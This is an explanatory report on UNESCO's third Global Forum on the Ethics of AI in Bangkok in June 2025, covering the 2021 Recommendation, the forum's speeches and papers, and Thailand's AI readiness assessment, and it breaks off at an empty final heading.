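# UNESCO's third Global Forum on the Ethics of AI, Bangkok, June 2025

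## What the forum was and why UNESCO held it

The third Global Forum on the Ethics of AI was an international conference on how governments handle the ethics of artificial intelligence, held in Bangkok from 24 to 27 June 2025. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, organised it with the government of Thailand. UNESCO's member states had adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (the Recommendation) in 2021, and UNESCO wanted governments to compare their progress in applying it. In The Star's *UN agency pushes AI ethics standards as US-China tech rivalry deepens* (2025), Irakli Khodeli, who heads UNESCO's AI ethics unit, described the event as "not a talk shop" but "a workshop for members to exchange notes".

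### A voluntary text with a few fixed duties

A "recommendation" is a legal category at UNESCO. The General Conference, where each member state has one vote, can adopt conventions by a two-thirds majority or recommendations by a simple majority. Under Article IV of UNESCO's *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022), each state must submit either kind of text to its "competent authorities" within a year of the close of the session, and the General Conference later considers states' reports on what they have done. The 2021 session closed on 24 November, so governments had until 24 November 2022 to submit the Recommendation to the domestic bodies that could act on it.

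In UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the General Conference recommends that states apply the provisions "on a voluntary basis", by "whatever legislative or other measures may be required". The text sets no penalty for governments that don't act on it, and UNESCO's Constitution bars the organization from intervening in what are essentially a state's domestic matters. UNESCO also combines compulsory paperwork with voluntary application in other fields. In an evaluation of its reporting system for culture, UNESCO (2024) noted that all member states must report on three recommendations in that field, though none is legally binding.

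In November 2021, journalists were already asking what future a non-binding agreement could have. UNESCO officials replied that member states realise the world "needs" it and that it was a step in the right direction, according to Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021). A better answer is that the Recommendation requires UNESCO to build instruments that help governments check their own progress. One of those instruments supplied much of the agenda in Bangkok.

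### What the Recommendation contains

The General Conference commissioned the text in November 2019, and government-nominated experts negotiated the draft in April and June 2021. Around 300 people took part, representing 102 member states and 49 observers, according to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021). The General Conference adopted the final text on 23 November 2021.

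UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI has 141 paragraphs. It deliberately gives no single definition of AI, because any definition would have to change with the technology. It covers any system that can "process data and information in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour", at every stage from research to disassembly.

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence sets out four values: human rights, freedoms and dignity; a flourishing environment; diversity and inclusiveness; and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. These serve as "motivating ideals", which ten principles make more concrete: proportionality and doing no harm; safety and security; fairness and non-discrimination; sustainability; privacy and data protection; human oversight and determination; transparency and explainability; responsibility and accountability; awareness and literacy; and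 adaptive governance involving many stakeholders.

Many of these principles are generic, but the Recommendation's detailed provisions are more specific. It says that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance and that, as a rule, humans should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems. People should know when an algorithm has informed a decision. If the decision affects their rights, they should be able to get the reasons and put their case to a member of staff who can correct it. States should not give AI systems legal personality, so that responsibility always rests with a person or an organisation. However, the provisions usually say "should", and the Recommendation acknowledges that its principles can conflict. For example, more transparency may mean less privacy, and the Recommendation calls for the balance to be assessed in each situation.

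The largest part of the text sets out eleven areas of policy action: ethical impact assessment, governance and stewardship, data policy, development and international cooperation, environment and ecosystems, gender, culture, education and research, communication and information, economy and labour, and health and social well-being. Some provisions are quite specific. A state that acquires AI for uses such as law enforcement, welfare or health care should have oversight authorities monitor the technology's social and economic impact (UNESCO launched a network for AI supervisors at the Bangkok forum). Humans should always take the final decision on a patient's diagnosis and treatment. Other provisions are much looser. For instance, states are only "encouraged" to consider certification schemes for AI systems.

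### The two tools

Countries would start with very different laws, infrastructure and scientific capacity, so paragraph 49 has UNESCO develop two tools for states that want them. The Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM) is a questionnaire and procedure for finding gaps in a country's laws, institutions and capacity for ethical AI. The Ethical Impact Assessment (EIA) examines a single AI system.

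In a flyer that shares the title of its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, UNESCO reasoned that nobody can codify and regulate every aspect of AI without stifling innovation, and that things can go wrong at any stage of a system's life. The flyer presents the ethical impact assessment (EIA) as an aid developers can use to adjust their algorithms. The Recommendation itself is more demanding. It calls on governments to adopt a regulatory framework with a procedure for such assessments, particularly for public authorities, and to include external review. AI systems that pose potential risks to human rights should also undergo broad testing before their release.

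Paragraph 131 also mentions a methodology for evaluating, both in advance and afterwards, whether a country's AI ethics policies are effective and efficient. This methodology gets less attention, and the flyer omits it from its list of tools. Such an evaluation differs from measuring readiness, because a country can have a strategy, a law and an agency, and so look well prepared, without anyone knowing whether these have reduced any harm.

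The RAM was the most important tool at the Bangkok forum. According to GCED Clearinghouse's *The 3rd Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, an event listing from before the forum, results from the RAM's use in over 60 countries would frame the discussions, and the purpose was to move "from principle to action". By the time of the forum, The Star put the number of participating countries at more than 70. Neither figure separates countries that had finished an assessment from those that had only begun one.

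### 193 states or 194?

Accounts of the Recommendation differ on how many states adopted it. The figure in the title of UN News' *193 countries adopt first-ever global agreement on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) was UNESCO's entire membership at the time. This did not include the United States, which had left in 2019 and attended the 2021 negotiations as a non-member observer, like the Holy See. It rejoined in July 2023 as the 194th member state because the Biden administration was concerned about China's growing influence in the organisation, as Voon (2023) reported in *The United States officially rejoins Unesco*.

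By 2025, some news coverage confused the number of states that had adopted the Recommendation with the number of UNESCO members. The Nation's report on the opening, *Thailand unveils AI ethics centre, pledges major investment at UNESCO forum* (2025), says the Recommendation "has now been endorsed by all 194 member states". The Thaiger's *UNESCO*, an article on the forum's results, says 194 states "adopted" it. It is safer to say that 193 states adopted the text in 2021 and that UNESCO had 194 members when the forum met, since one country rejoined in 2023, after the vote.

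In July 2025, the month after the forum, the United States announced that it would leave UNESCO again, as reported in UN News' *UN laments US withdrawal from its educational and cultural agency* (2025). Under UNESCO's Constitution, a withdrawal takes effect on 31 December of the year after the notice, so the United States remains a member until the end of 2026.

### From Prague to Bangkok

UNESCO held the first of these forums in Prague in 2022 and the second in Kranj, Slovenia, in 2024, according to The Day After AI's *UNESCO to Host Global AI Ethics Forum in Bangkok*. Some listings, including Digital Watch's *Global Forum on the Ethics of AI 2025*, give Ljubljana, the Slovenian capital, instead of Kranj. The Bangkok forum was the first of the series held in Asia and the Pacific. Some local coverage overstated this. Bangkok Post's *Ministers pledge to make Thailand an AI learning hub*, for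 example, described the forum as the region's first international conference on AI ethics.

Thailand announced in December 2024 that it would host the forum from 25 to 27 June 2025, according to Asia Education Review's *Thailand to Host UNESCO's 3rd Global AI Ethics Forum in 2025* (2024). The same article says the country was rolling out its own RAM at the time, so the host was also a test case for the tool under discussion. ASEAN TechSec's *Thailand Hosts 2025 UNESCO Global Forum on the Ethics of AI* lists three ministries that shared the work with UNESCO: the Ministry of Education, the Ministry of Digital Economy and Society, and a third covering higher education, science, research and innovation. By May 2025 the dates had changed to 24 to 27 June, and the venue was the Centara Grand hotel and convention centre, according to *Thailand, Led by DPM Prasert, to Showcase Leadership in Hosting*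 (2025), a press release from Thailand's Electronic Transactions Development Agency (ETDA).

The theme was "Ethical Governance of AI in Motion". According to Digital Watch, the forum aimed to assess progress since 2021 and explore how to continue, with human rights, gender equality and sustainability as the main concerns. GCED Clearinghouse listed it as a category IV meeting, which is an international congress rather than a negotiation. The Recommendation itself had come out of a category II meeting, where government experts worked through a draft.

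### The order of events

On the afternoon of 23 June, the day before the forum officially started, the Centara Grand hosted a side event on AI and future generations, which people could also follow online. *Enabling Ethical AI for Present and Future Generations*, the programme page from BRIDGES, lists it as the first of two linked side events on 23 and 24 June.

The programme planned for the first day, 24 June, consisted of strategic and ministerial sessions on AI governance and regional cooperation, according to Pattaya Mail's *Thailand to host UNESCO Forum on ethics*. IEAI, an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, reported that its executive director, Caitlin Corrigan, took part that day as a member of two UNESCO expert networks, Women 4 Ethical AI and AI Ethics Experts Without Borders.

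Prime Minister Paetongtarn Shinawatra presided over the opening ceremony on the morning of 25 June, which ETDA broadcast live from 08:55. ETDA had announced a keynote session and a "scene-setting" dialogue to follow, along with the launch of a Thai centre for AI governance. Sessions continued until 27 June. ETDA's published programme included AI in education, AI in disaster risk reduction, and the ethics of combining AI with quantum computing. Alongside the main forum, the organisers planned academic paper presentations, startup pitch competitions and workshops on topics such as children's rights, and the Thai government scheduled a "Bangkok AI Week" at venues across the city.

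Because the ceremony fell on the second official day, participants numbered the days differently. Globethics (2025), an ethics organisation that helped found the forum's new civil society network, called 26 June "Day 2". A later Globethics (2025) article dated the forum 23 to 27 June, which includes the side event Globethics co-organised on the 23rd.

### How many people came

The attendance figures are harder to reconcile than the dates. Before the forum, Bangkok Post reported that the hosts expected more than 800 participants. On 26 June, a day before it ended, Globethics reported over 1,000 "stakeholders". Seven months later, IRCAI's *UNESCO publishes official proceedings from the Global Forum* (2026) gave a total of more than 2,700 participants from 90 countries. IRCAI, an AI research centre under UNESCO's auspices, had run the forum's call for papers with UNESCO, so it was closer to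 the organisers than the news outlets were.

The reported number of countries also varies. The Thaiger, drawing on an interview with Khodeli, reported stakeholders from 88 countries, including 35 ministers, along with 13 intergovernmental bodies and companies such as Microsoft and SAP. Pattaya Mail's *Thailand hosts 3rd UNESCO Global Forum on AI Ethics at Centara Grand*, a report on the opening, gave the figure as over 104 countries. None of these sources explains how it counted, so reconciling 1,000 people with 2,700, or 88 countries with 104, would be guesswork. Both country figures are roughly half the 194 member states that advance publicity said would send delegates.

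## What speakers and researchers said in Bangkok

### The opening speeches

Prime Minister Paetongtarn Shinawatra and UNESCO's director-general, Audrey Azoulay, gave the main speeches at the opening on 25 June. Both speeches were largely about who would gain from AI.

The Nation reported that Paetongtarn set out three goals. The first was to spread the benefits of AI. It can help farmers manage water, help doctors diagnose illness early and tailor lessons to individual pupils, but she said more had to be done to bring such uses to developing countries and vulnerable groups. The second was to guard against misuse, especially misinformation and deepfakes (convincing fake images, audio or video), through clear regulation, better tools for verifying content and widespread digital literacy. The third was to put people first. She said AI should support workers instead of replacing them, and governments,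 businesses and educators should cooperate on retraining.

The first and third goals can conflict. A diagnostic tool may be cheap enough to reach more rural clinics because it needs less of a doctor's time. Retraining helps people who lose work this way, but it doesn't stop an employer from replacing them. Paetongtarn also announced spending on AI infrastructure and a Thai centre for AI governance, and said Thailand was developing a tool to track how UNESCO's members apply the Recommendation.

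Azoulay's main worry was inequality. According to The Nation's *UNESCO chief praises Thailand as cultural hub embracing ethical AI balance* (2025), she expected AI to boost economies, bring health care to remote areas and make farms more productive, but warned of a widening gap between those who can benefit and those left behind. She argued that AI development requires international cooperation because it is global. The Reporter Asia's *UNESCO Taps Thailand to Host Global Summit Shaping AI Ethics* gives a longer account that also covers biased algorithms and job losses, but it doesn't quote Azoulay on either point, so they may be the outlet's own additions.

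Her conclusion holds better for some inequalities than for others. A government can retrain workers or extend internet access without anyone else's agreement. It has much less control over the gap between countries, because a handful of companies in a few countries build the most capable systems. Azoulay mainly described help for public officials, including the RAM and UNESCO's training of more than 8,000 judges and legal professionals. She also mentioned UNESCO's business council on AI ethics, whose members include Microsoft. None of this supplies a country with chips or engineers, though it may help officials decide which systems to buy and on what terms.

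### What the panels added

Some of the companies and governments with the most influence over that gap did not attend, including OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and government delegations from the United States and China, The Star reported. (UNESCO paid for the newspaper's reporting trip, but this detail does not make UNESCO look good.) Asked about the rivalry between the two countries, Wisit Wisitsora-At, the top civil servant at Thailand's digital ministry, said Thailand would not take sides and would try to develop its own AI ecosystem. UNESCO's Irakli Khodeli acknowledged that governments had different priorities for now, with some stressing security and others access to AI.

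Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, said countries can easily agree on a term such as transparency but find it much harder to turn it into practical measures. Rachel Adams, who runs the Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa, described a more basic obstacle, saying many civil society groups had lost funding since President Trump closed the US Agency for International Development.

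Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and philosopher, gave the keynote on 25 June. *The 3rd UNESCO Global Forum on the Ethics of AI* (2025) is the video recording of it.

A panel discussion followed. *กำหนดการพิธีเปิดและการแถลงข่าว*, an agenda for the opening from Thailand's National Security Council, lists the speakers as Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, who chairs UNESCO's commission on the ethics of science and technology; David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute in Britain; and the Vietnamese business leader Nguyen Thi Phuong Thao. According to ASPBAE, an adult education association whose secretary-general attended the forum, one conclusion was that designers should make AI that supports people and doesn't imitate them. Human-like systems can mislead users and make developers seem less accountable. The Recommendation's rule against legal personality for AI is based on similar reasoning.

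Leslie proposed replacing the technology industry's old motto, "move fast and break things", with "move fast and save things". ASPBAE took this to mean building quickly but ethically. The slogan gives no guidance on what a developer should do if a competitor won't wait as long as a proper check takes.

Kao Kim Hourn, secretary-general of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), sent a recorded message about the region's plans. ASEAN's *Recorded Remarks at the 3rd UNESCO Global Forum* lists an ASEAN guide on AI governance and ethics, an expanded version of it, a "responsible AI" roadmap and a proposed ASEAN AI Safety Network. None of the four is a law, so the region's approach at that point was voluntary, much like UNESCO's.

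The discussions on women in AI produced more specific requests. Caitlin Corrigan of IEAI sat on a panel of women leaders in AI policy and technology. IEAI's summary lists three needs: data on gender gaps in AI specifically, not just in science and engineering as a whole; governance that prioritizes and funds gender equality; and more attention to AI harms that mostly affect women. The first is probably the easiest to act on. The third depends on it to some extent, since showing that a system harms one group more requires separate figures for women and men.

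Theodore Lechterman, a philosopher at IE University in Spain, moderated a panel on AI in scientific research on 26 June. In IE University's *Theodore Lechterman leads discussion on AI in Scientific Research*, he says that researchers face "a jungle of competing norms" but that areas of agreement are emerging. Antonio Aloisi, also from IE University, presented research on the use of AI in Spanish legal practice to a panel on the judiciary.

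### How the research workshop chose its papers

UNESCO and IRCAI invited papers in two tracks. The first, for law, public policy, ethics and the social sciences, took its themes from the Recommendation's policy areas, such as gender, culture and ethical impact assessment. The second, for computer and data science, covered topics such as e-government and privacy. According to IRCAI's *Global Forum on the Ethics of AI (GFEAI) 2025* (2025), applicants had until 1 May 2025 to submit an abstract of 500 to 1,000 words, including preliminary findings or arguments. All submissions were to be peer reviewed, with priority for evidence-based, interdisciplinary work, and applicants were to hear the result by 31 May.

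The organisers chose 36 papers, and Lechterman chaired a full-day workshop on 24 June. They then honoured 12 of the papers, with three first, three second and three third prizes and three honourable mentions. IRCAI's *12 Best Papers Recognized for Advancing Ethical AI at the Global Forum* (2025) describes the submissions as "numerous" but gives no total, so it is hard to know how selective the process was. A month is also a short time to review abstracts from around the world. The proceedings, which UNESCO released in January 2026, consist of 36 research abstracts, according to IRCAI. They are a good guide to what people were working on, but a reader can't check most findings from an abstract.

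Several winners described projects that they or their employers ran, so their papers may be well informed but are not independent evidence that the projects worked. Yomna Omran, who works on AI governance at Egypt's communications ministry, shared first prize for a paper on Egypt's mix of binding law and softer tools, such as a 2023 charter for responsible AI. The paper presents this mix as a model for other countries in the Global South. A paper on Brazil's national AI observatory, which tracks federal spending on AI and court cases about its use, shared third prize. One of its seven authors was a senior researcher at IRCAI itself.

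The Southeast Asia AI Policy Observatory, which shared second prize, was also described by people involved in it. Shi Hao Lee and Supheakmungkol Sarin started from the problem that information about AI policy in the region's 11 countries was scattered and hard to find. AI Safety Asia built a website that maps AI governance initiatives in all 11, so that officials, researchers and civil society groups can compare them. The organisation held six roundtables with over 1,000 participants, conducted more than 30 interviews and went through three rounds of beta versions between September 2024 and March 2025, which produced a working beta version. Many people had a chance to comment on the tool, but in June 2025 it was too early to tell whether it helped officials make better policy.

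Nuttapat Ngernshoosri and colleagues reported the clearest numbers among the winning papers. Their mobile app, Tagtime Medicare, reminds older people to take their medicine and lets them scan a radio tag on the pill bottle to see the correct dose. In a pilot test, missed doses fell by 9.3%, time spent on medication tasks fell by 72%, and 90% of users were satisfied. IRCAI's summary doesn't give the number of users or mention a comparison group, so the drop in missed doses could be due to chance or to the extra attention people receive in a trial. The summary also doesn't make clear whether the app uses AI, which reminders and radio tags don't require.

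Juan Manuel Martínez García, who teaches philosophy in Colombia, received an honourable mention for a paper arguing that UNESCO's EIA should do more than manage risk. He drew on the philosopher Linda Zagzebski's exemplarism, a theory that people come to understand virtue by admiring those who have it. A team that treats an assessment as a set of rules may follow them without caring about their purpose, particularly in a company that values speed. He therefore wants the assessment to present developers with ethical role models from the technology world, so that developers want to build trustworthy systems for its own sake.

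The proposal addresses a weakness of checklists, which cover only the problems their writers anticipated. However, a company could choose role models that flatter it, and an outside reviewer would find it harder to check whom a team admires than whether it tested its system for bias. The proposal is more convincing as an addition to the external review the Recommendation calls for than as a substitute.

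### The side events and their statement

Critics of AI and people outside government had more opportunity to speak at two linked side events. The BRIDGES Coalition, a UNESCO-backed network for sustainability research, coordinated the first on 23 June, and Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok hosted the second on 24 June. The university's programme for the day, *Seeding Ethical AI Stewardship for Shared Global Futures*, included sessions on health, cybercrime and peacebuilding, and a panel of young people from Nepal, India and Thailand.

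Sanjana Hattotuwa, a special advisor to the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, gave one of the more sceptical talks. In *Lived experience over liked algorithms*, Hattotuwa (2025) acknowledged that the VIEWS forecasting system can identify likely conflict zones up to three years ahead, and that one company's drones detect landmines with 95% accuracy, fifty times faster than older methods, but argued that peace depends on things such systems don't capture. A model may find the patterns that precede violence without capturing why a particular insult carries centuries of humiliation for one community. If developers train it on Western peace agreements, it may favour signed documents over traditional reconciliation. It may also miss rural and elderly people, whose support often decides whether a peace lasts.

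Hattotuwa asked peacebuilders to keep using AI, but to treat it as a tool, involve communities affected by conflict in its design, and watch for military uses and surveillance. His main fear was that AI would succeed "at prioritising the wrong things", because gathering data is easier to speed up than building trust. He gave examples of this but no measurements, and forecasts could also free up time for the slower work. His strongest point is that a warning of war is useless unless people in power act on it.

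The organisers published a joint statement from the two events on 25 June. *From Dialogue to Action* (Sellick, 2025) lists eight drafters from the partner organisations, including Steven Hartman of BRIDGES, Surichai Wun'gaeo of Chulalongkorn University, Fadi Daou of Globethics and Mel Sellick, a researcher at Arizona State University. The others came from bodies such as the Club of Rome and the World Academy of Art and Science.

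*Seeding Ethical AI Stewardship for Shared Global Futures* (2025), by the BRIDGES Coalition, sets out 14 priorities. The coalition wants societies to govern AI as a public good, with fair access and public accountability, and wants communities to have a say in how others use their data. It says AI systems should explain their reasoning to users and protect local and indigenous knowledge as well as academic work. It wants AI to reach a net zero carbon, water and ecological footprint, and eventually to help restore damaged natural systems. It also calls for harmonised legal frameworks across countries and a stronger role for UNESCO as a neutral convener.

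Sellick describes this as "actionable guidance", but most of the priorities don't specify who should act or by when. The net zero goal, for example, has no date and no method for measuring a system's footprint. The partners end with more practical commitments to explore how their priorities could help UNESCO refine the RAM and to share recommendations for its planned toolkit on "nature-positive" AI.

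### No declaration by governments

A drafting group that worked for the partner organisations wrote the side events' statement. States did not negotiate or vote on the text, so it does not represent any government's position, although Globethics lists two Thai public bodies among the co-organisers of the first event.

There is no sign that governments adopted a declaration of their own in Bangkok. Ministers met behind closed doors on 24 June, according to *Program Highlights "The 3rd UNESCO Global Forum on the Ethics of AI"* from Thailand's National Security Council. When IRCAI and ASPBAE summed up the forum's results, they named two new networks, one for supervisory authorities and one for civil society and academia, but no declaration. The agenda for the opening included the announcement of a national commitment, "Thailand's Commitment on the Ethics of AI".

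ASEAN's digital ministers adopted the *2025 Bangkok Digital Declaration* (2025), a government text whose name could be confused with the forum's, at a different meeting on 17 January 2025, five months before the forum. The next UNESCO forum, in Riyadh in September 2026, did produce a statement after its closed ministerial meeting. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia, UNESCO, ICAIRE Call for Stronger International Cooperation on AI Ethics* (2026), more than 60 ministers and international representatives attended, but the statement came from Saudi Arabia, UNESCO and a Saudi-based research centre.

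### Risks from the most capable systems

Most of the forum's published topics were about how particular parts of society use AI. IRCAI counted 22 thematic sessions and 11 side events, on subjects including gender, the environment, health, disabilities, education, culture, neurotechnology, quantum computing and the courts. IRCAI's list has no session on the dangers specific to the most capable systems, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping their developers' control. The call for papers didn't include that theme either, though such a paper could have fitted under its broad heading of ethical design and development.

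Some participants may have raised these dangers, since IRCAI's list gives only examples of session titles and ministers held one of their meetings in private. People who work on AI safety, including Zeng, were also present, and the ASEAN secretary-general mentioned a safety network. But OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, which could have answered questions about such systems, were absent. At the opening of the Riyadh forum 15 months later, UNESCO's deputy director-general, Åsa Regnér, said that AI "is advancing at unprecedented speed, while governance struggles to keep pace", according to Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026).

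## How a country assesses its readiness, with Thailand as the example

Chile was the first country to finish a readiness assessment using the RAM. *RAM Methodology*, an indicelatam.cl article on Chile's experience, put the number of countries using the method at about 50, and a September 2024 presentation from the Asian Development Bank (ADB, 2024) put it at 58. According to The Nation, more than 70 countries were using it by the forum in June 2025, including seven of ASEAN's ten members.

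### From political backing to a published report

UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) contains the questionnaire and an example plan for carrying out the assessment. Countries can adapt the plan to their circumstances and budget.

UNESCO first seeks high-level support in the government, because the assessors will need ministries to cooperate. At the same time, it sets up a national stakeholder team. Ideally, this includes a specialist from a regional UNESCO office, someone from the country's national commission for UNESCO, officials from the ministry in charge of AI and from other ministries, academics, and representatives of civil society and business. A local consultant or research organisation coordinates the team and combines its work. UNESCO's headquarters helps, and can send an outside expert on AI ethics.

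The country then holds a launch event, where senior politicians publicly show their support, UNESCO trains the team in the method, and everyone agrees on a plan with milestones. After that, the team fills in the questionnaire. According to indicelatam.cl, public officials do much of this in practice, while workshops add the views of companies and civil society. In Chile, a commission from several ministries handled the questionnaire, and 300 people took part in workshops across six regions.

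Partway through, the team can hold a workshop to see what is missing. UNESCO expects some data to be hard to get and suggests going back to the senior officials who backed the project, which is one reason to win their support early. At a concluding workshop, the team presents a draft report to a wider group for comment and discusses whether the country should adopt UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment. UNESCO then publishes the final report on its online observatory. The report comes with a roadmap suggesting which institutions the country should build or strengthen.

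### The five dimensions

The questionnaire opens with a few general questions, such as which ministries are responsible for AI. The other questions fall into five groups, which UNESCO calls dimensions.

The legal and regulatory dimension covers data protection, government purchasing, freedom of information and what people can do if an AI system harms them. The social and cultural questions range from the gender gap in internet use to whether there is enough online material to train AI in indigenous languages. Under science and education, the team reports on research spending, publications, degree courses, school computers and the number per head of "Kaggle grandmasters", a title for top performers on a data science competition site. The economic dimension covers jobs, investment and exports, and the technical and infrastructural dimension covers internet access, data centres, technical standards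 and the quality of official statistics.

The answer to many questions is a number already in a public database, and someone may fill in those answers beforehand. Other questions need a written answer, usually first about whether a law or policy exists and then about whether it works.

The question on national AI strategies is a good example. If a country has a strategy, the team answers ten sub-questions about it:

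- Has anyone assessed its efficacy?
- Does it have an ethical component?
- Did a diverse team write it?
- Did that team consult academics, business, civil society and others?
- Does it refer to AI's effects on human rights?
- Does it include a detailed implementation plan?
- Is a dedicated body leading the work?
- Does it allocate a budget for its measures?
- Does it require impact assessments before some uses of AI?
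- Does it provide for monitoring and evaluation?

A government can easily publish a strategy, so the sub-questions about money and evaluation are probably the most revealing. UNESCO encourages teams to consider the same points for other policies, even where the questionnaire doesn't include them.

### How Thailand did its assessment

Thailand launched its assessment on 4 December 2024 at an event with 168 participants. The organisers held feedback sessions on 19 February and 14 March 2025 and a workshop on 6 May to validate the findings. The Thailand Development Research Institute (TDRI), a policy research institute, worked on the assessment. Its web page for the resulting report, *Thailand AI Readiness Assessment Report 2025*, is dated 26 June, the third day of the forum.

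According to UNESCO's *Thailand Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025), NECTEC, a state research centre, led the assessment on behalf of the Ministry of Higher Education, Science, Research and Innovation. TDRI contributed to the consultation, policy analysis and recommendations. The European Union funded the assessment, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technology, supported it through a project on technology standards.

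The team surveyed or interviewed more than 30 institutions from government, universities, business and civil society, but the descriptions of who attended the launch and the three later meetings don't mention civil society. Some activists may have attended, but the people most likely to object to a government AI system seem to have had less say over the draft than the agencies that might run one.

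### What the assessors found

Thailand had no law that directly governed AI, though several agencies had issued voluntary ethics guidelines. Its 2019 data protection act allowed people to see, correct and delete their data, but gave them no explicit right to object to an automated decision. Government computer projects costing more than 100 million baht needed approval from a committee that considered technical feasibility and value for money, but not human rights. The freedom of information law had no procedure for asking how public bodies used AI.

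Thais do have some protection. A 2008 law on unsafe products could apply to an AI system that causes harm, and the data protection regulator takes complaints. The regulator received 616 in the year to September 2024, up from 204 the year before. In one survey, nearly 88% of people had heard of the data protection act, but fewer than 4% understood it well.

The social findings were mixed. Nearly 90% of the population uses the internet, and the gap between towns and other areas is under six percentage points. But women make up only 16.7% of software developers, and most of the government's AI tools work in Central Thai, in a country with 62 ethnolinguistic groups. On infrastructure, UNESCO's report praises Thailand's fast broadband but counts 33 data centres in Bangkok and only nine elsewhere. Thailand also had no established system for testing, auditing or certifying AI.

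Thailand spent 1.21% of GDP on research. The assessors want this to reach 2.5% by 2030, with 0.5% to 0.7% of GDP for AI alone. These targets are extremely ambitious. Based on the report's figures for 2021, 0.5% of GDP would be about 80 billion baht a year. The government had set aside 1.29 billion baht for AI research from 2023 to June 2024. Companies would presumably pay for part of the increase, but in 2022 firms in computer programming and consultancy spent only 47.5 million baht on training, research, planning and development.

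TDRI lists a shortage of 80,000 AI professionals among its five key insights. I would treat this number with care.

 

The estimate comes from the higher education ministry, which also promotes large AI training programmes. The same chapter of the report describes demand for AI skills as limited, citing TDRI's count of 22,800 AI-related job postings in the year to March 2025. The two claims could both be right if the ministry was estimating future needs, but the assessors don't reconcile them.

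The figures on business use can also be read in different ways. In a survey by ETDA, 18% of organisations used AI and 74% were preparing to. The executive summary of UNESCO's report calls this "promising momentum", while the economic chapter calls it "a significant adoption gap". Neither passage defines "preparing", which could range from discussing a product to testing one.

### From a question to a recommendation

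One sub-question is whether anyone has assessed the national AI strategy. Thailand's strategy runs from 2022 to 2027, and a National AI Committee chaired by the prime minister is responsible for carrying out, monitoring and evaluating it. The assessors found that the annual report gives a general overview of achievements but no detailed analysis of limitations or problems. They said the strategy needs an evaluation before it moves from one phase to the next. By the time they said this, the second phase, planned for 2024 to 2027, should already have begun.

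The assessors therefore recommend a proper system for monitoring and evaluation, typically with performance indicators, data collection and regular reporting. They rate this as a high priority for 2025 to 2026 and suggest that the National AI Committee take charge of it. The system would be an improvement, but an outside evaluator would have been a better choice because the committee would be judging its own work.

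None of the RAM's eleven sub-questions on data protection covers a right to object to automated decisions, so the Thai team seems to have found this gap by going beyond the questionnaire, as UNESCO encourages. The team recommends changing the data protection act so that people can object to these decisions and appeal against them in areas such as credit, employment and education, but it rates the change as low priority, with a timeline that runs to 2030.

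UNESCO's report makes 22 recommendations and rates 14 of them high priority, including all four on investment, but it doesn't explain the ratings. The time needed to change a law might explain why one recommendation has a 2030 date, but not why it has a low priority. That rating is odd, because UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI calls for a way to challenge such decisions.

### Where the method can go wrong

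UNESCO accepts that teams may not be able to answer every question, and asks them to provide enough information to cover each category. Thailand's published report gives no budget for the national AI strategy, although the RAM includes a question about one. Another question is about how many top-performing girls, compared with boys, expect to work in science or technology at age 30. The Thai team had no data on this from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, and instead reported that about 61% of students had a clear idea of their future careers, a figure that isn't broken down by gender. Because the final report is in prose, a reader has to compare it with the questionnaire to notice such gaps.

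Using figures from outside sources causes other problems. UNESCO's report on Thailand dates the 1.21% figure for research spending to 2021 in one chapter and 2024 in another. On cybersecurity, the report cites a mixed result from the website Comparitech for 2023 and a much better one from the ITU for 2024, and calls the difference a "significant improvement". But Comparitech looked at things like malware and phishing, while the ITU scored laws, institutions and cooperation, so the difference doesn't show that anything improved.

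A footnote in the questionnaire mistakenly defines industry code 62 as securities and commodity brokers. A question further down the same page uses code 62.0 for computer programming, so a team that followed the footnote would report AI spending by brokers instead of by programming firms.

The government's role is a more serious concern. UNESCO says an independent consultant or research organisation will conduct the assessment. NECTEC is a research organisation, but it belongs to the ministry that co-wrote Thailand's AI strategy. The ministry's top civil servant is also one of the two secretaries of the National AI Committee. NECTEC helped develop Pathumma, a language model that the report lists among the country's notable achievements. The assessors still criticised the strategy, and insiders may know better where to find the data. But readers can't tell what an outside team would have added,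 or which findings it would have put first.

Finally, a government can accept the report and do nothing. Chile acted on its results. It was already updating its national AI policy during the assessment, and the new version included all of the RAM's recommendations, according to indicelatam.cl. The government also used the findings in an AI bill it sent to Congress in May 2024. However, the main people quoted on the benefits are the minister responsible and a co-founder of the consultancy that did the work. A country that isn't already revising its policy may also find it easier to put the report aside.

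It is easy to credit the RAM with things that would have happened anyway. The Thai assessors recommend a national centre for AI governance that builds on ETDA's expertise. That recommendation can't have prompted the AIGPC, the centre for training and exchange that Thailand announced at the forum, because UNESCO's report already describes the AIGPC as established.

### No ranking, but a second round

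UNESCO says the assessment is meant to encourage countries to exchange good practices and discuss what data to collect, not to rank them, though it allows comparisons on specific topics. Avoiding an overall ranking seems right, since teams may use local data that is not fully comparable when a country is missing from an international dataset. A ranking would also give governments a reason to make their answers look better. The assessments still include rankings from other sources, because many of the indicators come from them. The Thai report puts the country 7th in the world for cybersecurity, 67th for data science skills and 99th for open data.

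UNESCO intends countries to repeat the assessment because it expects their readiness to change. It keeps the documents from the first assessment so that a later one can build on them and track progress on the roadmap. Natalia González, who coordinates UNESCO's AI ethics work in Latin America and the Caribbean, told indicelatam.cl that rapid technological change will also require periodic reviews. The questionnaire also needs review, because the 2023 version has no question specifically about generative AI.

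Repeating the assessment is voluntary, and it is up to the country to contact UNESCO. The Thai assessors suggest repeating it after the national strategy ends in 2027. By then, the timelines for all 14 high-priority recommendations will have ended.

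## How supervisors and civil society were organised after the forum

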